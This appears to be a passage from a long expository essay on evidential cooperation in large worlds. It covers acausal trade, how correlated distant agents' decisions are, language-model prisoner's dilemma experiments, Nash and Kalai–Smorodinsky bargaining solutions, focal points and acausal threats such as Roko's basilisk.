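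Two well-informed civilisations could therefore agree about everything they can check and still disagree about how correlated they are. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, a deal became impossible when one thought it had 80 points of influence and the other thought it had only 20. More evidence about ordinary facts might not bring such estimates together. People who meet and keep missing profitable deals may notice others doing better and change their methods, but distant civilisations would never see what they had missed.

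Occasionally choosing at random can help agents who meet repeatedly, because it tests choices they would otherwise avoid. But it can also disrupt an arrangement that was working, and a civilisation that can't see the response learns nothing from it. Two agents could also pool everything they have learned and form a joint estimate. Distant civilisations can't do this unless each can model the other well enough to work out that estimate on its own. A program like FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so it doesn't need a numerical estimate of correlation. But an agent deciding whether to become such a program would still have to judge how others would choose if it did.

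Some estimates are still better than others. If we built a thousand pairs of similar programs and found that 900 pairs chose alike, it would be unreasonable to ignore this when judging another pair of the same kind. It is harder to apply the result to minds quite unlike the ones we tested. One person might think that *r* is 1 per cent for typical aliens and another might think it is 50 per cent, and no available experiment could settle the matter. Buhler assumes that there is an objective fact about whether two decisions are correlated, though he thinks his conclusions would be the same without that assumption.

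### Learning too much

Learning what others will do can remove the reason to cooperate, as the postal worker's tip did in the letter game. Suppose you think you are equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that a stranger has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. Your choice could then shift your estimate of that chance by up to 100 percentage points. If you first learn enough about the stranger to lower the estimate to 2 per cent, your choice can shift it by at most 4 points, from zero if you defect to 4 per cent if you cooperate. A civilisation that became very good at predicting others could therefore lose most of its evidential influence over them.

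This seems to be the opposite of acausal trade, where it helps to know your partner well. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a discussion of objections to ECL, tentatively suggests that the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge. A trader wants to know how its partner would respond to each action the trader might take. Knowing that can leave open what the partner will actually do, whereas a tip that the partner will defect settles it.

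Some information is worth having even for ECL. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that agents will pay for evidence about whether they have enough influence to make a deal worthwhile, if it is cheap enough. Suppose that you and a stranger can each pay $1 to give the other $3. You both know that your choices are equally likely to be perfectly correlated or completely unrelated. Paying raises the amount you expect to receive by $1.50, for a net gain of 50 cents. If you can both find out which case you are in and pay only when your choices are correlated, you each expect to gain half of $2, or $1, so it would be worth paying up to 50 cents to find out.

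The kind of evidence worth seeking changes if influence runs in only one direction. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has 50 percentage points of influence over Bob but none over Carol, Bob has the same influence over Carol only, and Carol has it over Alice only. Alice should help Carol, who has influence over her, because doing so is evidence that Bob will help Alice. She then expects to receive $1.50 for her $1. Helping Bob would instead be evidence that Bob will help Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. So an EDT agent should help those who think they have influence over it, as long as the chain of influence eventually leads back to the agent.

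Now suppose that each of these 50-point influences is equally likely to be total or absent, and that Alice can pay 10 cents to learn which is true of any one of them. If she helps Carol only when she learns that she has influence over Bob, she spends less, but Bob is then likely to help Alice only when he has influence over Carol. Alice's expected gain falls from 50 cents to 15. If she instead helps Carol only when Carol has influence over her, Bob's matching policy is to help Alice whenever Alice has influence over him. Her expected payment falls to 50 cents and her expected receipts stay at $1.50, so her expected gain is 90 cents after paying for the information.

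An EDT agent that expects to learn too much to keep cooperating might try to build a successor that will. Finnveden argues that it would want the successor to help those whose choices were correlated with its own choice of successor. Suppose that Alice and Bob each build an agent that can pay $1 to send the other builder $10. Each can build either an agent that always defects or an updateless one, and two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice. If Alice thinks her decision about what to build is no evidence about Bob's, she will build a defector, because an updateless agent would send Bob money without making him any more likely to have built one that sends money back. So a high correlation between the agents doesn't help if their builders' choices aren't correlated.

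Finnveden notes that we don't yet have a formal decision theory under which learning can never do harm, and suggests that it might be wise to steer early AI systems away from such questions until both sides understand them better.

### Experiments with people

Experiments can show whether people or language models act on evidence that they are similar, and whether those with different interests tend to choose alike. But nobody can run these experiments on agents who share no history with us. People share an evolutionary past, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing.

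Shafir and Tversky reported in 1992 that people cooperated more often in a one-off prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's move than when they did, whichever move it was. This fits EDT, because once you know the other player's move, your choice is no longer evidence about it. It also fits "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could affect a move the other player has already made. Neal attributes some people's choices in Newcomb's problem to this kind of thinking. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that people follow EDT, and it doesn't show whether the players' choices were correlated.

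Even frequent agreement between agents would not show that their choices are correlated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that reviews of many experiments found that people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Two people who each cooperated at that rate would make the same choice about 53 per cent of the time even if their choices were independent.

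### Telling language models that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to being told how similar they are to the other player. They gave each model a similarity score from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

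Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They began to cooperate consistently somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, though it cooperated slightly more as similarity rose.

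Judging by their written reasoning, the models that cooperated did so mostly to get more points for themselves. A language model that checked this reasoning for 17 possible justifications rarely found concern for the players' total welfare. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of responses. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, as a causal decision theorist would.

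Many models read the score as the probability *p* that the other player would make the same choice, but they differed about what that player would do otherwise. Most assumed it would defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, that makes cooperation worth 3*p* and defection worth 1, so a selfish player should cooperate when *p* is above one third. A few assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to the 71 per cent calculated earlier. A score between the two thresholds therefore justifies cooperation under the first assumption and defection under the second.

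Kundu and colleagues also propose a "similarity equilibrium", in which no player would gain by changing strategy if each other player followed the change with a given probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. If two players with Hofstadter's payoffs always cooperate and one starts to defect a small fraction *y* of the time, that player on average gains 2*y* from exploiting the other and loses 3*by* because the other may follow. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when *b* is at least two-thirds.

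They prove that in any such equilibrium, each of *n* players comes within

*R* × (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

of what it would get from the best shared strategy, where *R* is the difference between its best and worst possible payoffs. If *b* is 95 per cent, the shortfall is at most 5 per cent of *R* with two players, but it could be as much as 62 per cent with twenty. The models also found it much harder to cooperate in a game with more than two players. This is a warning for ECL, which involves enormous numbers of agents. But the formula only limits how bad the result could be, and when each agent's contribution counts separately, many weak correlations can still add up to a good reason to cooperate.

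These results support Oesterheld's case in one respect. The models had competing goals, since each was trying to earn points for itself, yet most would cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent. But their goals differed only in whose points counted, whereas a civilisation that loves music might differ from us in more than which outcomes it prefers.

The models were also bad at judging when similarity was relevant. In further tests, Kundu and colleagues based the scores on how similarly the models answered questions about subjects such as science or moral dilemmas. The choice of subject made almost no difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Models asked to compare their reasoning with another model's tended to conclude that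 the two were very similar. Distant civilisations might make the same mistake and cooperate because of a resemblance that was no evidence of how the other would decide.

Other experiments suggest that a shared way of reasoning matters more than a shared origin. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to share their reasoning, not on whether it was the same model. Agents would have to behave this way for ECL to work between strangers, but the finding doesn't show how often strangers share their reasoning.

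### Do capable models converge?

Buhler's argument would be weaker if capable agents tended to adopt the same decision theory whatever their origin. Kundu and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, greater capability was associated with more favourable attitudes towards EDT, a trend Oesterheld and others first found in 2025. This is some evidence of convergence, but models can learn the arguments for EDT from human writing, and a model that favours EDT when answering questions may not follow it.

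Cooperation varies much more. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, producing more than 800,000 decisions. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four most capable models all had rates between 69 and 71.5 per cent.

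This supports Buhler's view that agents often behave alike because they share an origin, and it shows that similar abilities don't guarantee similar choices. But a shared origin doesn't guarantee them either. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

Many of these games lasted several rounds, so a model might cooperate only to encourage the other player to cooperate later. The last round is closer to the situation of distant agents, who can expect no response. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Cooperation in the earlier rounds therefore poorly predicted what a model would do when nobody could respond.

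Affonso's figures measure how often models cooperate, not how closely their decisions are correlated. Two models could each cooperate 70 per cent of the time without their decisions being correlated at all. Researchers could test the dispute between Oesterheld and Buhler more directly by giving copies of one model different goals, varying the arguments they read, and checking whether their decisions changed together. They could then compare those copies with unrelated models that shared the same goal. If the copies' decisions changed together more closely, shared reasoning would matter more than shared values, at least for minds that learned from human writing.

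## How a single compromise could be chosen without talking

Even if our choices are closely correlated with the music-lovers' choices, we and they still have to settle on the same deal. Usually many deals would be better for everyone than no deal, and each side has its own favourite. We can't haggle with them because we can't communicate, so each side has to arrive at the same deal separately.

Treutlein illustrates the problem with Alice, who has 10 units of some resource, and Bob, who has 5 and lives in a different universe. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns within each universe, so *x* units spent on it in one universe are worth √(2*x*) to him. If they both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. This is wasteful, because Bob's last units add little to his goal, while Alice's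 first unit could add a lot to it. They do best when Bob's goal gets the same amount in both universes and Alice's goal gets the rest.

| Spent on Bob's goal in each universe | Alice gets | Bob gets | Weight on Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal (0 and 5)** | 10 | 3.16 | – |
| **1.25** | 12.5 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| **1.85** | 11.3 | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| **2.5** | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

Every amount between 1.25 and 2.5 is better for both than no deal, but Alice wants it to be low and Bob wants it to be high. If each spends the amount they prefer, Alice spends 1.25 on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2.5 on it. Alice then gets 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82. If both spent 1.875 instead, Alice would still get 11.25 and Bob would get 3.87.

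That mismatch wastes very little, but others cause larger losses. In another of Treutlein's examples, two parties can each reach a total of 1 in more than one way. Each can produce half a unit for itself and half for the other, or each can take 2 for itself at a loss of 1 to the other. If one party shares and the other grabs, the sharer ends up with −0.5 and the grabber with 2.5, although each followed a plan that would have given both parties 1 if the other had followed it too. This particular ambiguity disappears if returns diminish smoothly, as they do for Bob, because each party then has only one way to do its part in a given deal.

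### One set of weights for everyone

Treutlein uses a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi to support Oesterheld's proposal of a single compromise utility function. If the compromise ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever every party does, it must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

Treutlein also proves that, when utilities are separable, everyone has to use the *same* weights or some possible gains will go to waste. To see why, suppose that we could put on 3 more concerts by giving up one forest, while the music-lovers could protect one more forest by giving up 2 concerts. If both sides do this, there are as many forests as before and one more concert. Such improvements are available until both sides face the same rate of exchange between forests and concerts, which is what happens when they all give forests and concerts the same relative weights.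 (If returns change abruptly at some point, slightly different weights can still lead to the same plan.)

The last column of the table shows the weights for Alice and Bob. They reach the middle deal if both count one unit of Bob's utility as worth 1.92 units of Alice's. In the mismatch, Alice used a weight of 1.58 and Bob used 2.24.

The same reasoning explains why some trade is nearly always possible. An agent that has been serving only its own goal as well as it can loses almost nothing by shifting a tiny part of its effort towards someone else's. The economist Robin Hanson calls this idea marginal charity. How far the trade can go depends on how quickly the losses grow as the agent shifts more effort.

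None of this determines what the weights should be, since every efficient deal corresponds to some set of weights.

### The trouble with a common scale

One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to rescale the parties' utilities so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes, and then add them up. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended this method as giving people equal voting power. They showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it makes each person equally likely to change which option wins.

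Treutlein objects that scaling utilities to equal variance and maximizing their sum can leave a party worse off than no deal. Suppose two parties each get 0 if they both serve themselves. The first can instead give up 1 to give the second 3, and the second can instead give up 1 to make the first lose 3. If every combination of acts is equally likely, the two parties' utilities have the same variance, so the method adds them without rescaling. The total is highest, at 2, when the first party gives up 1 and the second gains 3. The first party would then get -1 instead of the 0 it gets without a deal, so it has no reason to take part.

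Treutlein argues that even an updateless agent has some beliefs about whether it will gain from the arrangement, and will refuse if it expects to lose. So an updateless first party would not necessarily accept in advance, even if it could easily have been in the second party's position. The example is extreme, because no deal could have benefited both parties. It shows that a common scale can produce a compromise in which one party gains at the other's expense, but not how often this would happen. Treutlein leaves open when such methods would benefit everyone, and prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards.

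### What a fair bargain looks like

Bargaining theory starts from the set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. It then asks which outcome satisfies a few plausible principles, or axioms. Treutlein begins with four:

- Nobody does worse than at the disagreement point.
- No other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
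- Measuring one party's utility on a different scale doesn't change the outcome.
- Swapping the parties' names doesn't change how the bargain treats them.

Many rules satisfy all four axioms, so we need a fifth. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash added the axiom that removing outcomes nobody would have chosen should not change the result. Only one rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, satisfies all five. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob, this is the middle deal in the table, where Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68.

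The economist Terje Lensberg later derived the same rule using a different fifth axiom, which Treutlein finds very appealing. Under that axiom, if some parties accept their shares of a good bargain and the rest renegotiate what remains, the rest should end up with the same shares as before.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main alternative to the Nash solution in 1975. In their solution, each party's gain is proportional to the most it could gain. Suppose that we and the music-lovers can divide a gain of 10 however we like. Both solutions give each side 5. Now suppose that the music-lovers can't gain more than 5. The Nash solution still gives each side 5, because the limit only rules out outcomes we wouldn't have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives us 6.67 and the music-lovers 3.33, because the most we could gain is now twice the most they could.

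People disagree about whether the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fairer. Treutlein argues for the Nash solution with an example in which two forest-lovers and one music-lover divide a surplus of 1 between forests and music, and both forest-lovers benefit from whatever goes to forests. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to forests and half to music, as it would if there were only one forest-lover. The Nash solution gives two thirds to forests, so each party in effect directs a third of the surplus. This difference could be very large if enormous numbers of civilisations share a few values.

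Treutlein also thinks distant agents are more likely to choose the Nash solution. Its formula is simple, and its axioms remain natural with more than two parties, while its rival's become rather contrived. Models of haggling also lead to it. In the best-known model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance that talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the result approaches the Nash solution. Small errors about what is feasible also change the Nash solution only slightly, which matters for agents who have to estimate everything.

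As further evidence, Treutlein reports that searches of the academic literature found over ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the alternative, but notes that this might be because Nash's came first and was more famous. Paper counts are also a poor guide to what civilisations without Nash's work would choose. The axiom about scales is more restrictive than it looks, because it rules out comparing how much a gain matters to different parties. A civilisation of utilitarians, who make such comparisons all the time, might never consider a rule that forbids them.

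### Bargaining with unknown partners

Alice and Bob each know exactly what the other wants and can do. Distant agents don't, so Treutlein combines bargaining with the model of types described earlier. When there are very many agents, what you do in your own universe hardly affects your total. A deal is then good for you if you expect to gain more from agents of other types than you expect to lose from agents of your own type also keeping the deal.

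The exchange of 10 forests for 25 benefits us only if there are more than 40 per cent as many music-lovers as forest-lovers, so we will switch only if we think music-lovers make up more than about 29 per cent of the two groups. The music-lovers apply the same test to their estimate of the forest-lovers' share. Both estimates can be too low, since each side might take its own existence as evidence that its type is common. If each thinks that only 20 per cent of civilisations are of the other type, neither will switch, even if the types are equally common.

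Doubts about how others reason have the same effect. Suppose half of all civilisations love music and the other half love forests, but only a quarter of the music-lovers would take part in such a deal, while all the forest-lovers would. Then only one participant in five would be a music-lover, and the exchange would fail.

The bargain also has to account for how common each type is. Treutlein adopts a version of the Nash solution by Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten, which weights each type by its prior probability so that nobody can change the result by relabelling one type as two. In one example, three quarters of agents belong to one type and a quarter to the other, and everyone knows this. A deal raises the common type's payoff from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39. The common type gains slightly more in absolute terms, but the rare type gains more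 relative to its starting payoff, about 55 per cent compared with 23 per cent.

The model assumes that all agents have the same prior probabilities and know that the others do. Treutlein calls this unrealistic and is unsure how much of the case for cooperation holds without it. The model also assumes a limited number of types. If nearly every civilisation had unique values, no type would be common enough for the effects of its members' choices to far outweigh those of your own.

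### When partners are rare

A worked example shows how quickly a deal shrinks when each side thinks the other is rare. There are two types, and each believes that a share *q* of agents are of the other type. The value of working on a goal is the square root of the resources spent on it. If every agent gives a share *y* of its resources to the other type's goal, each can expect an average of

(1 − *q*) × √(1 − *y*) + *q* × √*y*

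from each agent. This is highest when

*y* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

Each agent expects 1 − *q* without a deal and √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) with the best deal. At *q* = 1/2, the best deal raises this from 0.5 to about 0.71, or by 41 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein compares this case with one in which value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The best gift is then *q*. In the logarithmic case, the table's figures are for agents with a billion units of resources each.

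| Share of the other type (*q*) | Gift, square root | Gain, square root | Gift, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| **1/4** | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| **1/10** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

Treutlein credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing the effect in the square-root columns. Armstrong called it a "double decrease". When partners are rarer, you expect to receive less help, so it makes sense to give less. Your partners reason the same way, so each one you do have also gives less. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to the square of *q*. If civilisations with different values rarely reason as we do, a deal with square-root returns could be hardly worth working out.

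With logarithmic returns, a small share of a vast quantity is already worth a great deal. A tenth of a billion units produces 89 per cent of the value of the full billion, compared with 32 per cent under square-root returns. Treutlein connects this to "Paretotopia", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for a future in which reaching some agreement matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share. The advantage grows with the amount at stake. With only 100 units each, the gain is 70 per cent when *q* is a half and 3 per cent when it is a tenth.

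Logarithmic returns also make it less important for everyone to pick the same deal. Suppose *q* is a half, but each type puts nine tenths of its resources into its own goal because it thinks the fair deal favours itself. With square-root returns, they gain 26 per cent instead of 41. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, they gain 88 per cent instead of 93, and even a type whose goal received a tenth of everyone's resources would be 78 per cent better off than with no deal. Failing to pick the same deal therefore matters most for values whose returns diminish slowly.

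### What counts as no deal

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what each agent would get without a deal. Suppose Alice thinks Bob would get 2 without a deal, instead of 3.16. She would then calculate a Nash solution of about 12.2 for herself and 3.3 for Bob, instead of 11.3 and 3.84. Agents who agree on the rule can therefore still choose different compromises if they disagree about the disagreement point.

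People who bargain face to face can walk away, and the outcome if they do is the disagreement point. Distant agents never negotiate, so it isn't obvious what their disagreement point would be. The natural candidate is the Nash equilibrium in which every agent ignores the others and pursues its own interests, since this is what they would do if their choices were independent. Another candidate is the outcome of threats, which raises its own problems. But using the Nash equilibrium also creates problems when there are more than two parties.

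### Groups that would do better alone

Distant agents don't have to include everyone in a compromise. We could decide to cooperate only with civilisations that have a lot to offer, and take our decision as evidence that they are doing the same.

In one of Treutlein's examples, A, B and C each get 3 if they all serve themselves. A and B can instead each produce 2.5 for each of them, or 2 for each of the three. C can do almost nothing for the others. The Nash solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67, so C gains the most while contributing nothing. A and B would get 5 each if they left C out. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same fault, since it also gives C the largest gain.

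An outcome is stable if no group of agents could all do better by cooperating only with each other. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. Here the core includes the outcome in which A and B get 5 each and C gets 3.

In many games the core is empty, meaning that whatever the parties agree on, some group would rather leave. Treutlein uses a 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf to prove that the core is not empty when utilities are separable, under one assumption about how the remaining parties respond when a group leaves. They may form any group and adopt any compromise that is efficient for its members, however bad it is for those who left, but they may not hurt anyone merely to punish them. The result is encouraging for total utilitarians but doesn't cover average utilitarians, whose utilities aren't separable.

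A stable deal may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose that A and B have different private goals and a goal in common, and that C happens to benefit when they pursue the private ones. If everyone serves themselves, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15. If A and B work on their common goal, they get 8 each and C gets 5. They will therefore reject any deal that gives them less than 8 each. But if A and B both get 8, C can't get 15, so no stable deal leaves everyone at least as well off as when all serve themselves. Finnveden's game with three buttons has the same structure, with Z in the position of C.

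Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using universal selfishness as the disagreement point. Treutlein instead suggests asking what each party could secure if all the others formed the efficient compromises that were worst for it. In the example above, this lowers C's starting point from 15 to 5, which makes a stable deal possible.

But it doesn't guarantee that the Nash solution will select a stable deal, although Treutlein offers it for that purpose. In the earlier example, where C can do almost nothing for A and B, the new disagreement point is still 3 for each of them, so the Nash solution still gives C the largest gain, and A and B would still rather leave. Civilisations that wanted a stable deal would need another rule, and they would also have to choose the same one.

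### Beliefs that can hold a deal together

Bargaining theory assumes that the parties will keep their bargain. Distant agents can't enforce a bargain, so each must believe that keeping it is best, given what it believes about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting alone.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought of a different test in the 1980s but put it aside for years because he doubted that it made sense. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) starts from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of acts. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if each act a player might take is best for that player *given what it indicates about the others' acts*.

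Suppose both players are certain to cooperate. The test depends on what a player who defected should expect, but this is undefined if defection has probability zero. Spohn therefore supposes that both players defect together with a small probability ε and otherwise both cooperate. A player who cooperates can then expect 3 and one who defects can expect 1, however small ε is. Cooperating remains the better act as ε shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

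A dependency equilibrium differs from the correlated equilibrium mentioned earlier because a player's beliefs about the others change with the act the player is considering. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus argue that this isn't magical thinking, because a common cause can correlate two choices. For example, the two prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma story have committed many crimes together and may have come to think alike. Civilisations that have never interacted have no such history, but Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their reasoning might correlate their choices instead, as a logical connection or an abstract kind of common cause.

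The weakness of dependency equilibria is that there are so many of them. Every Nash equilibrium is one, including mutual defection. The players can also be in a dependency equilibrium when each is equally likely to cooperate or defect and their choices match five times in seven. That match rate is the 71 per cent threshold from earlier, at which cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, about 2.14.

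Some dependency equilibria are absurd. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In one equilibrium they never meet. Each believes that if they choose Bach, the other will be at Stravinsky, and if they choose Stravinsky, the other will be at Bach, so they have no reason to prefer either concert.

A general result confirms how permissive the test is. Spohn proved that any definite plan for two players is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends this to many agents who are unsure of one another's types and can choose from a continuous range of acts. Such results are called folk theorems. In the proof, each player expects the others to follow the plan if that player does, and treats their own departure from it as a sign that the others will act as in the Nash equilibrium.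 A player who departs can then expect no more than the Nash equilibrium would give them, so they stay with the plan.

It follows that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium when the disagreement point is universal selfishness. But so is every other deal between Alice and Bob in the table, including the two that give one of them all the gains. The theorem shows that agents *could* rationally keep any of these deals if they had suitable beliefs, but it gives them no reason to hold the beliefs that support one deal over another.

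Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point. If we look for a simple rule with plausible axioms and find this one, similar agents will probably do the same. Treutlein calls this an informal judgement about psychology that no equilibrium analysis supports.

### Focal points in the laboratory

Thomas Schelling, the economist for whom Schelling points are named, argued in 1960 that people can often coordinate without talking if they notice the same clue. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested when people succeed at this, using games in which players only have to match. To separate what people like from what they expect others to choose, participants first pick any item from a list, then earn money by guessing what somebody else picked. Researchers can compare these answers with what people choose when both players earn money for matching.

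In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same one of three names as an unseen partner. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only city alongside two obscure presidents. Two players paired at random would have matched about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if everyone had chosen at random. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin, and matching was hardly better than chance.

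The students could see which name was different. When told to match on the odd one out, 80 per cent chose Tianjin, even beside the famous presidents. Without that instruction, the famous names led them to think about what others would find prominent, which left them with two equally good answers. Players therefore need an option that stands out, and they must all be looking for one that stands out in the same way. A civilisation looking for the simplest formula and one looking for the most equal division could both reason well and still choose different bargains.

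Even people from neighbouring countries may use different methods to match each other's choices. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which Dutch players had to match on one of five cities. Mannheim was the only one that wasn't a capital, and 44 per cent chose it, although only 17 per cent had guessed that others would pick it. English players with a similar list, in which Calais was the odd one out, mostly chose Paris. The lists weren't identical, so the difference may not be purely national. Bardsley and colleagues saw skill in these results, because most players in each country used the same method as their compatriots. A Dutch player paired with an English one could not have relied on a shared method.

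In all these games, the players cared only about matching. Bargaining is harder because the parties also care about what they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* by varying the payoffs. In one game (described in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited"*), two players had to choose the same Chicago skyscraper, either the Sears Tower or the much less well-known AT&T Building. When both players earned the same amount at either building, the Sears Tower's fame helped them match often. When each building paid a different player slightly more, its fame helped much less and the players frequently failed to match.

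Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people more likely to choose the prominent option when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. Coordination in the unequal games stayed close to the rate game theory predicts for players who randomize optimally.

These results are discouraging for the Nash solution as a focal point, because any choice between bargaining rules favours some parties over others. If tiny differences in payoff can stop students from meeting at a famous building, civilisations with much more to gain from one rule than another might do even worse. But the students may have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to superrational agents. Crawford and colleagues think the pattern fits players who try to stay one or two steps ahead of a less thoughtful opponent. Superrational players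 would expect similar opponents to reason as they do. If one of them leaves the obvious meeting place for one where it would earn a little more, that is evidence that the other is doing the same, and they will miss each other because they earn more at different places. They would therefore have a reason to ignore small differences in payoff and stay with the obvious choice, provided the same choice is obvious to both.

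## Threats, early commitments and free riding

If agents can settle on a deal without talking, they might also be able to extort one another that way. Suppose the music-lovers have forests in their region that they would normally leave alone, but they adopt a policy of burning them unless they predict that we will make music. They can't tell us about the policy, but we might work it out, just as we might work out that they would protect forests in exchange for music.

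For an EDT agent, the calculation is the same as for a trade. With the same probabilities as before, giving in is worthwhile if the forests at risk are worth more than 12.5 times what we give up for the music. A CDT agent ignores the threat just as it ignores the offer, unless it might be in the simulation that the music-lovers use to make their prediction.

### Refusing to give in

Burning forests does nothing for the music-lovers in itself. Suppose it takes effort that could have produced 5 concerts, and that they gain 25 concerts if we give in. If they think we will give in with probability *x*, they expect the threat to bring them

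25*x* − 5(1 − *x*)

concerts, which is positive only if *x* is more than one sixth. If they predict that we would refuse whatever they did, they expect to lose 5 concerts by threatening us, so they have no reason to start.

An agent that refused every offer as well as every threat would miss good trades, so the best policy seems to be to respond to offers and ignore threats. An updateless agent can follow this policy because it considers in advance how others will respond to the policy. An EDT agent that has already concluded that the threat is real gives in, because refusing would be evidence that the forests will be harmed. This gives anyone who can predict the agent's response a reason to threaten it.

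The best-known acausal threat is "Roko's basilisk", named after the LessWrong user who suggested in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for years, and the idea became famous. The argument is weak. Once such an AI existed, punishing people could not change how much help it had received, so the threat could work only if people had predicted the AI's policy in some detail and were disposed to give in to it. Nobody can predict an unbuilt AI that well, and it is just as easy to imagine one that punishes people who *did* help.

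Critch thinks worst-case trades like this are the wrong focus, because dwelling on a single partner who might treat us badly is a poor way to find good trades. He has heard that thinking about acausal trade harmed some people's mental health, and he blames the way others had framed the subject. His advice about where to direct attention is sensible, but it doesn't show that acausal threats could never work.

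### When refusal isn't enough

It can be hard to tell a threat from a hard bargain. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on what we treat as the default. Suppose that the music-lovers have been protecting 20 forests as a favour and will stop unless we make music. This is a threat if the default is what they do now, but an ordinary offer if the default is what they would do for their own sake. Two drivers heading straight for each other might crash because both refuse to give in to threats and each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat.

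Some threateners may also not respond to our refusal. If the music-lovers predict only what forest-lovers do in general, and more than a sixth of forest-lovers give in, the music-lovers gain by threatening all of them. Our own refusal then doesn't protect us, except as evidence that other forest-lovers refuse too.

A threatener might also have bound itself to a policy while expecting us to behave differently. Commenters debated this on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for research on preventing conflict between AIs. One argued that smart agents could deter unfair demands without destroying everything when deterrence failed. Suppose you are dividing a gain of 10, you think 5 each is fair, and the other side demands 8. You could accept with a probability of 60 per cent. The other side then expects 4.8, less than the 5 it would have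 got by asking for an equal split, and you expect 1.2 instead of the nothing you would get by refusing outright.

The agenda's author replied that the other side might have committed to demanding 8 because it thought you would always accept. Making that demand of someone with your policy is a mistake, but the other side has already made it, and the deal now fails four times in ten. This reply seems right, because a policy of refusal deters only those who predict it before they commit.

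### Bargaining from a threat

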